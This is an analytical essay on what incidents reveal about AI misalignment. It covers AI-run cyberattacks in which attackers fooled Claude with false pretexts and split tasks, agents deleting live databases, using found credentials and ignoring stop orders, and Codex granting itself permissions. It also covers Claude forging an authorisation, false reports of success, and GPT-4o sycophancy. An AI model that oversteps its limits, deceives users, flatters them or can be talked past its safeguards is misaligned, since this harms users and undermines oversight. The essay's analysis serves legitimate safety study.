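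| Armed police robots that attack a crowd | People may blame the police or the robots' manufacturer | Limits on robots |

The pandemic row closely fits Yudkowsky and Soares's bioweapon example. Even if investigators suspected AI, they would need records that the AI company might not have kept, and a careful terrorist could have split the work among several accounts and models. Cyberattacks are easier to connect to AI, but even severe ones are not always remembered. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but people noticed it because it caused queues at petrol stations.

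These forum writers already want to halt the development of stronger AI, and they use the analysis to argue against waiting. The analysis is also incomplete, because all four rows describe people using AI as a weapon or a tool of force. The writers left AI that acts against its own operators for later work. A different forum writer imagined such a case, in which an AI that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update, and by the time investigators find the common cause, most of the public has lost interest. The deaths would be strong evidence of misalignment but might still change very little.

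Repeated warnings may also wear people out. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares name this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology warrants the alarm, people have learned to ignore it.

Years of earlier alarms evidently did not stop everyone from reacting to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) observes that little about the attack was new, yet the mood in AI policy seemed to shift. A campaigner quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) said people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit", though 80,000 Hours thinks the incident has still had too little attention.

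### What its holders would accept as informative

A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* would want a warning shot to show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment. An AI that defeated security measures in a way that made sense only as an escape attempt would qualify, but one that occasionally wrote insecure code or discussed escape plans after enough prompting would not. By this standard, nearly all misuse and most accidents are uninformative about misalignment.

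The July attack comes close to being a clear warning of misalignment. The agents were highly capable and knowingly broke the rules, although their aim was a test score, not freedom. Sabien called the attack about as clear a warning shot as the industry is going to get, and Cotra also doubts that another clear one will come. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) discusses the agents prominently in its review of the year. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested that AI systems might never do anything unambiguously alarming while they were still too weak to be dangerous. The attack is some evidence against that suggestion, and therefore against the most pessimistic form of their view.

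Yudkowsky and Soares also say that AI companies cannot learn from a failure as NASA did from the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed the spacecraft's three crew members. NASA understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. OpenAI has since done part of this by tracing July's behaviour to what its training had rewarded, but nobody has published an account of what the reward changed inside the model.

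## What criminal and state misuse shows about AI acting on its own

The terrorist in Yudkowsky and Soares's example is imaginary, but real criminals and at least one state-backed group have used AI agents to do most of the work in attacks on companies and governments. Security researchers have called some of these attacks autonomous, which can mean either that an agent worked for hours without help or that it chose its own goal. An agent that works for hours without help is very capable, but a person may still have chosen its goal.

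### Four attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the group to the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets, and Claude did most of the rest. At certain points a person had to approve the next step, such as exploiting a weakness that Claude had found or taking a particular set of stolen data.

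Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's models against Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered this from the attacker's conversations with Claude, which were in public view. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Some of the supposed victims dispute Gambit's account. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the Jalisco state government denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

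Another target was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes how the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to gather intelligence there. Claude found a server connected to industrial equipment, judged it a valuable target and tried to get in, but failed. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

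The security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the operator of a ransomware attack, in which the attacker locks up a victim's data and demands payment. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware that an AI model ran from start to finish. Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of the attacker's code. They contained a running commentary on the purpose of each step, which people seldom write in throwaway code. When a login failed, the attacker produced a correct fix 31 seconds later. It also acted on planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

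| Attack | AI's share of the work | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | 80–90% of "tactical" work | Speed, number of requests and patterns of activity |
| Mexican agencies | About 75%, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* | The essay gives no method |
| Water utility | No figure, but Claude was the "primary technical executor" | More than 350 recovered files, mostly scripts that AI had written |
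| JadePuffer | All of it, in Sysdig's judgement | Commentary in the code, speed of corrections and response to planted text |

### What "90%" measures

Anthropic's figure leaves out strategy, which people handled themselves, and the human share looks quite different under other measures. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was only about 3–4%. But people made every decision to move from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports more than 1,000 prompts and more than 5,000 commands in the Mexican attacks, or about five commands per prompt, so a person was steering throughout.

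The speed of the GTG-1002 operation, which reached several requests per second, proves that nobody was typing each request. Anthropic says it also proves that the model was working autonomously, but ordinary scanning software works faster than any person too, and nobody considers it autonomous. The 31-second fix in the JadePuffer attack is better evidence of autonomy, because it addressed the fault that had caused the failure. Even so, Sysdig could not see what instructions the operator had given the model. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, cites Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks an unskilled person was still directing the model.

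Critics suspect the companies exaggerate. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value", because it gave defenders none of the technical traces needed to recognise the attack. Anthropic sells the model its report describes, and Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. These are good reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution.

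But companies do not always gain from exaggerating. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the Mexican attacker's requests, while Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed data the attacker collected. Anthropic disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which makes its product look less reliable.

The difference between AI doing 50% and 90% of the work in an attack is large, though the usual reply to the critics is that the exact share doesn't matter. If human labour is the only limit, a gang that hands half its work to AI can run twice as many attacks, and one that hands over 90% can run ten times as many. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that most experts see little difference in significance between the two figures, since even partial automation lets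 less skilled groups attack more targets. They are right that either figure is worrying.

The dispute matters less for misalignment than either side suggests. Even a figure of 100% would mean only that the agent needed no help to carry out the orders it had been given.

### Faster and cheaper, with the same goals

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no AI model to sell, reported in November 2026 "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that AI let attackers work faster, more persistently and at lower cost, partly because they could use inexpensive open models or buy access from illegal resellers. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were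 also "noisy", meaning easy to detect, though the agency warned that this could change.

This supports the view that AI has so far mainly made crime cheaper to commit. Dragos likewise found nothing new in the techniques used against the water utility, and it warned against hype about autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors are trying to achieve.

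If agents were pursuing their own goals in these crimes, some attacks should make little sense from the criminals' point of view. Few published cases fit that description. This is only weak evidence against misalignment, because investigators would probably attribute an odd step to a mistake. In the JadePuffer case, for example, the program encrypted the victim's files with a random key and kept no copy of the key, so the victim could not have recovered the files even by paying. Incompetence is by far the most likely explanation, and extortionists botched attacks long before they had AI.

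Researchers can also measure hacking ability without waiting for a crime. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute has built. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". A real attack adds evidence that such abilities work outside tests, at least against organisations with poor defences. Someone who already trusted the test results should therefore change their mind less after an attack than someone who had ignored them.

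### Fraud

Criminals who commit fraud use AI mostly to persuade people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An AI company can see what a scammer asks its model to write, but not how much money victims lose.

Victims know what they lost, but they often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote to them. A cloned voice works because the victim believes it is a relative's. Official statistics based on complaints will tend to miss cases where AI was most convincing, and they may include cases where the victim only suspected AI. To work out how much AI contributed, investigators would need to match reported losses with scammers' records or AI companies' logs. Even then, they would have to estimate how many victims would have fallen for an ordinary scam.

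Fraud can also increase greatly without any change in what the AI tends to do. Suppose a scammer writes 50 messages a day and fools one recipient in 1,000, or one person every 20 days. With a model that writes 50,000 equally persuasive messages a day, the scammer will fool 50 people a day, a thousand times as many. This increase comes from the number of messages and doesn't require the model to have any goal of taking people's money.

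Persuasion is still a relevant capability, because an AI trying to escape control might need to deceive people. But a scammer can succeed by fooling one person in a thousand. An AI that had to deceive a particular engineer would need a much higher success rate, and a failed attempt could expose it.

If a charity told an agent to raise money honestly and the agent invented sick children, the case would be more informative about misalignment than a billion-dollar scam run by a gang using AI, even if the sums were tiny.

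### How much misuse raises the risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the probability of sufficient capability at 0.3, of harmful propensity at 0.05 and of failed safeguards at 0.2, again treating the three as independent. After a series of AI-run cyberattacks, they raise the probability of sufficient capability to 0.9 but leave the other two unchanged, because the misuse gave them evidence only about capability. The probability of all three together rises from 0.003 to 0.009.

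Before: 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.003

After: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.009

The risk has tripled, from 0.3% to 0.9%, so even someone who cares only about misalignment has good reason to take misuse seriously. But further attacks of this kind can hardly raise it more, because even if capability were certain, propensity and safeguards would limit the risk to 1%.

Suppose a second person agrees about everything except propensity, which they put at 0.5. Their estimate also triples, from 3% to 9%. The two people's estimates differ by a factor of ten both before and after the attacks. An attack can therefore alarm both people without bringing them closer to agreement about misalignment.

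More capable agents are probably better at defeating safeguards, so the factors in this calculation are not independent. If the probability of safeguard failure also rose, from 0.2 to 0.4, the first person's risk would reach 0.018, six times the original figure. However, the increase in capability from 0.3 to 0.9 is a high estimate, because robbing a badly defended agency is much easier than defeating people who are watching the AI agent and can switch it off.

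### Whether misuse ever reveals propensity

The water utility is the most promising case, because nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems. Dragos says Claude identified their importance "independently", and its analyst Jay Deen told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that Claude did so without prior context about such systems. WaterISAC's notice to the water industry, *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), also says the attacker had not explicitly asked Claude to do this. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* goes further and says Claude "recklessly seeded a cyber-physical attack" without prompting.

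That last description goes too far. The attacker had ordered a broad search of the utility's network for intelligence, and such a search should turn up a link to the water system, so Claude was following orders when it found one. Suppose a model that only follows orders would pick out the server in 90% of such searches, and a model with harmful aims of its own would do so in 95%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so the discovery is almost no evidence about Claude's aims. It would have been far stronger evidence if the attacker had told Claude to leave industrial equipment alone.

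The case is more informative about restraint. Claude recognised that the server was connected to critical infrastructure and carried on. It also interpreted a vague order broadly, and an agent that does this for a criminal may do it for an honest employer too. If a manager asked for a survey of the company's network, the agent might try to break into the pump controls, which the manager never wanted.

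Claude's compliance in the other cases is harder to interpret because the attackers lied to it. The GTG-1002 operators said they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and they split the work into pieces that looked harmless on their own. A well-meaning model that believed them would have helped, so Claude's compliance is evidence that it was easy to fool but almost no evidence that it had bad aims.

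In Mexico, the attacker pretended to be looking for security flaws in return for a reward, which many organisations offer. Claude objected when the attacker asked it to conceal its activity. "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," it replied, according to the transcript that Gambit supplied. The attacker then changed approach, and Claude went on to run thousands of commands, though it still refused some requests. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation here, because Claude had already explained what was wrong. But if the attacker started a new conversation, Claude may have had no record of its objection.

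Anthropic's own tests come closer to ruling out ignorance. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company's finding that, in some settings where they operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward chemical weapon development". Anthropic did not want this propensity, but going along with a malicious user is almost the opposite of pursuing goals that nobody supplied. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, did so without anyone directing them to.

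Excessive compliance can still be indirect evidence of misalignment. Anthropic trains Claude extensively to avoid harm, and these cases show that the training does not always work. If developers cannot reliably train a model to refuse to help with chemical weapons, they may also fail to train an agent to respect limits when it works alone. This evidence is modest, because resisting a determined liar is harder than behaving well when nobody is trying to interfere.

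Better evidence of propensity may come from cases where an agent failed its criminal user. The GTG-1002 operators wanted accurate reports, yet Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Neither Anthropic nor the attackers had asked for that. Anthropic calls it hallucination, the usual word for a model's confident errors. If Claude could not tell that its claims were false, it was only incompetent. But if its logs showed that a login had failed before it reported success, the false report would look more like reward hacking and would be evidence of misalignment, even though Claude was deceiving a spy.

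## Agents that delete data and ignore instructions: fault or misalignment?

AI agents have also harmed honest customers who gave them ordinary work. Nobody lied to these agents or tried to persuade them to bypass their safeguards, so their behaviour should be better evidence of their tendencies. But many of the customers had left important data badly protected, and agents also often make simple mistakes.

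### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an AI agent builds it. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing was supposed to change, and Fortune reported that the agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval. But nothing in the software enforced the freeze. The agent was working in development but could also alter the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible, and the company began separating development and live databases automatically.

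The Register also quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent broke the freeze again within seconds of one of his posts about the problem. The agent also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Lemkin said he had told it "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do this, apparently meaning the made-up records. According to Tom's Hardware, he was already complaining about fake data before the ninth day, so the fictional people may not have been an attempt to cover up the deletion.

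Afterwards the agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work. But Lemkin got the data back, and according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. An agent trying to play down the damage would have had reason to say the data was recoverable, so this false statement looks more like ignorance than a cover-up.

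### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system that customers don't use. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

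The agent had standing instructions never to guess, and not to run destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Going by Crane's account, nobody had told the agent to delete any storage or specifically told it not to.

The agent had access to far more than the task required. An unrelated file contained a token (a digital key) for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete live data. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a delete command sent directly to Railway's programming interface took effect immediately.

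When the agent ran into a problem with login credentials, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found the one in the unrelated file and sent the command. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

Crane's most recent usable copy was three months old. Railway later restored the data from its own disaster backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in.

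People have already classified the incident in incompatible ways. The chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI". *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task.

### Why a confession proves little

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that a model writes such a reply from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. By then the conversation contained the rules, the command that deleted the data and a question from an unhappy customer, so the agent could have written a convincing apology whatever caused the deletion. Models also tend to agree with their users. The reply is therefore not proof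 that the agent knowingly broke its rules, though many readers took it that way.

Suppose an agent would confess 90% of the time when its owner demanded an explanation, whether it had broken a rule knowingly or by mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a confession is no evidence of whether the agent knew it was breaking the rule.

The PocketOS confession is also weak evidence for the claims people based on it. The agent cited the rule about git commands, although the deletion was not a git command. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Anyone who believes the confession therefore has to believe that the agent did not know it was destroying live data, which would make the worst part of the incident a mistake.

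Replit's agent gave an even less reliable account. It was wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check, so there is little reason to trust its unverifiable claim that it panicked.

Records made before or during an incident are better evidence. Crane later went through the agent's session log and the project rules on screen for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. In the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, the agents wrote, before going ahead, that they were exceeding their authorisation. But *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) warns that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its output, and puts more weight on what an agent visibly does.

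### Who was to blame at PocketOS

Crane blames the vendors. PocketOS was paying for what Crane considered the best model on the market, and the agent had explicit safety rules, but it still deleted the data. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice to a model, and that the systems an agent acts on must enforce the limits. For example, Railway could require a person to type a volume's name before deleting it.

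Many programmers replied that the fault was Crane's. They argued that an agent should never have had access to such a powerful delete command, and that a tired employee would eventually have used it if the agent hadn't. They also asked why a company with paying customers had no independent copy of its data.

Railway's own account supports both sides. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers could already create tokens limited to a single project or environment, which contradicts Crane's claim that every token had full powers. But Abdelwahab admits that Railway did not make this option obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. Railway deserves credit for changing the design, since blaming the operator has hidden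 design faults in other industries.

Both readings are about safeguards, and neither explains why the agent looked for a key. Better tokens would have saved the data without changing that behaviour. At a company with tighter security, the agent might have sent the same command and received an error message. Nobody would have written about that failed attempt, though it would be equally good evidence of what the agent tends to do.

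The incident therefore involved two faults, and only the second is much evidence of misalignment. The first was deleting live data, which was incompetence if the agent really thought the volume belonged only to the staging environment. The second was overreach, because the agent took a credential from an unrelated file to do something irreversible that nobody had requested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used credentials they had found.

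### The facts of Krueger's three cases

Krueger concluded from three incidents in early 2026 that rogue AI had arrived. The facts are clearest for one of them, an attack on a programmer. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice".

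The agent's owner later released its standing instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing in them explicitly designed to produce such an attack, and they treat the case as misalignment. The instructions may still have encouraged a combative manner. Knowing what the same agent did after other rejections would help.

In the second case, Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told an agent not to act on her emails without her approval. The agent began deleting them in bulk and ignored repeated orders to stop, until she did what Krueger calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe what appears to be the same incident. In their account, the agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

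Part of this may have an innocent explanation. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and on a long job the software may condense the earlier conversation and lose an instruction. An agent that no longer had the order about approval could not knowingly defy it. Condensing is less likely to explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, because they were recent, but the software may have held those orders back until the agent had finished what it was doing.

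Very little is clear about the third case. Krueger cites reports that a Chinese agent used some of its host system's computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and calls the researchers' public explanation confusing. Without the logs, an outsider cannot tell whether the agent found that mining helped with some objective or somebody planted an instruction.

### Testing for a slip or a tendency

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, and whether it would do the same again. In smaller incidents, similar questions can help distinguish a one-off mistake from a tendency.

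Breaking a rule is defiance only if the agent had registered the rule. The best evidence that it had is reasoning from before the act that mentions the rule. In one of the cases Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted that it was in read-only mode, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file anyway.

Whether an agent continued after someone told it to stop can help distinguish a mistake from misalignment. A mistake should normally end when a person points it out. An agent that received the order is much more likely to carry on if it puts finishing the task above the user's instructions.

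Hiding what it had done would suggest that an agent was misaligned, because a merely confused agent has no reason to hide anything. A false statement alone doesn't show that an agent was hiding something, since models often state falsehoods by mistake. In another of the collected cases, Claude wrote a message authorising itself to publish a website, published the site, and later claimed that the user had written the message. This looks like forgery, though Claude could also have lost track of who had written what.

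Finding out whether the agent would do the same thing in a different setup requires an experiment. For PocketOS, researchers could build a copy of the staging environment, leave a token in an unrelated file and run the agent 1,000 times, with half the runs including a plain order never to delete storage. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 40 of the 500 runs without the order. If deletions fall to zero in the runs with the order, the original instructions were probably too vague. If they fall only to 35, the agent is mostly ignoring the order. The researchers could also tell the agent that the volume holds live data, to see whether it had deleted the volume because it didn't know this.

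| Case | Registered the rule? | Persisted after an order to stop? | Hid what it did? | Repeated it in a changed setup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably, since Lemkin repeated his orders | Yes, it broke the freeze again | Unclear; it made false statements | No published test |
| PocketOS | Unclear; the quoted ban covered only git commands | Nobody had time to give one | No sign of it | No published test |
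| Attack on Shambaugh | No known rule against it | No known order to stop | No, it published the attack | No published test |
| Yue's emails | Unclear; it may have lost the instruction | Yes, repeatedly | No sign of it | No published test |
| Cryptocurrency | Unknown | Unknown | Krueger says it mined "secretly" | Unknown |

The Replit case and the case of Yue's emails look most like a tendency, because both agents carried on after people objected, but neither is conclusive. The last column is the most disappointing, since an AI company could run such tests in an afternoon. The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence than any case in the table, partly because OpenAI did run such tests afterwards.

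### What METR's 44 incidents can show

Collecting more incidents can reveal which kinds of behaviour recur. METR's list of 44, which it first compiled for its *Frontier Risk Report*, includes only agents that took steps clearly against the user's intention, so it should contain few simple slips. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where they came from:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do. Its staff picked the most interesting examples after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating.
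- 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. METR believes that most of the 24 happened in real use.
- Two came from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It graded each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

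Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is reassuring about these incidents, but METR can't rule out much worse ones that companies missed or didn't disclose.

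The list is good evidence that knowing overreach is not limited to one model or one badly designed test. It can't be used to rank developers, because Anthropic's reports account for nearly half of it and the company may simply disclose more than its competitors. If readers ranked companies by the count, a company could most easily improve its rank by publishing less.

### Shaffer Shane's 698 incidents

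Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for incidents that never reach the news. They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, each with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One AI model discarded about 95% of them as irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence that an AI system had schemed or done something related, such as ignoring a direct order.

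The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents. They had told Claude to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. On a trial set of 52 posts, Claude's scores matched the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts' scores matched each other.

Most of the evidence was only moderate. About 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, which can mean that the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. Only the attack on Shambaugh scored 8, and nothing scored 9. The researchers also counted misaligned behaviour that was not hidden, so the 698 incidents do not all involve secret plans.

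The most damaging incidents were often the least convincing evidence of misalignment. A user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it wiped an entire drive, including years of photographs. A misunderstanding is enough to explain this. By contrast, Claude did little harm when it removed adult content from a user's configuration file without telling the user, but it clearly overstepped. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding may explain the worst losses in their collection. Anyone who ranks incidents by damage will therefore tend to focus on weaker evidence of misalignment.

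### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. This does not mean that agents became 4.9 times as likely to misbehave, because the number that researchers find depends on three things:

incidents found = agent tasks × incidents per task × share that users post and researchers find

Only the number of posted incidents is known. Suppose people gave agents 10 million tasks in the first month and 49 million in the last, and posted the same share of incidents throughout. There would then be about 6.5 posted incidents per million tasks in both months, so the agents would have become no more likely to cause one. If the number of tasks had only doubled, to 20 million, the rate would have risen to about 16 per million, roughly 2.5 times as high.

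Rapid growth in use is plausible, because OpenClaw and several models better suited to agent work came out during those months. The researchers compare the increase they found with the number of posts that passed their first filter, which grew only 1.7-fold. This is some evidence that the rise was not just due to more people complaining about AI, but the number of posts doesn't measure how many tasks people gave to agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rise reflects a stronger propensity, wider use or changes in reporting.

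AI companies could supply much of the missing information. They know roughly how many tasks their agents carry out, and they could search a random sample of logs for ignored instructions while protecting customers' privacy. Even a rough estimate of how often agents ignore instructions would be more useful than more screenshots of individual cases.

### Unreliability as the rival explanation

Agents' erratic behavior may be enough to explain Lemkin's experience. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the Replit deletion as a failure of reliability. Kapoor and co-author Arvind Narayanan also wrote the "normal technology" essays.

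They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for airline customer service, and ran each task five times. To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they took the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, and calculated:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, because both results are predictable. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs, and only 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The researchers averaged this score over all the tasks and found low consistency across the models. They also found only small gains in overall reliability during two years in which the models became much more capable. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

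An erratic agent will eventually break a rule that it usually follows. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking a standing instruction each time it acts. After 1,000 actions, there is about a 63% chance that it has broken the instruction at least once, even if it has no tendency to put its own aims first. A customer like Lemkin might easily see this happen over several days of work.

This makes any single deletion weaker evidence of misalignment, but it doesn't rule misalignment out. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately did not measure value alignment, and warn that a consistent agent can still pursue goals the user does not share. For example, a perfectly reliable agent might search for stray credentials every time.

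The two explanations also predict different patterns of error. If agents are only erratic, some of their mistakes should be too cautious, such as asking for approval they already have or leaving files they should have deleted. If training has made them put finishing the task first, they should do too much more often than too little. Publicly reported incidents do show this second pattern, but they would even if agents were only erratic, because people rarely publicize cases where an agent deleted too little.

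Complete test records avoid this problem because they include the dull failures. In the customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which looks more like a calculation error than defiance. The newest models also broke the rules much less often than older ones. This is evidence against a general decline in obedience, although these tasks gave agents much less reason to cheat than the impossible tasks that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

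## Sycophantic chatbots and sudden changes of character after updates

Chatbots that only produce text can still harm people. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and within three days it was clear that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage this sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

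### How a thumbs-up became flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers using several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

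Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58, if approval counts for 20% of the total, but the flattering one scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, if approval counts for half. Once approval counts for more than about 38%, training will push the model toward flattery, even if nobody decided that it should flatter people.

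OpenAI believes something like this happened. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new signal, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account gives no weights for the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and here the users meant no harm. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the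 update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI acted quickly, but the fault was unusually easy to see. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy objective, but it is still a proxy, since someone could be satisfied for months with a chatbot that reinforces their delusion.

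### What the lawsuits allege

Families and users have sued OpenAI over much worse harm than flattery. In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT steered their conversations towards philosophy unprompted and, over three months, persuaded him that life was suffering and that death would free him. The plaintiffs in the other two cases, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis, from which they are recovering.

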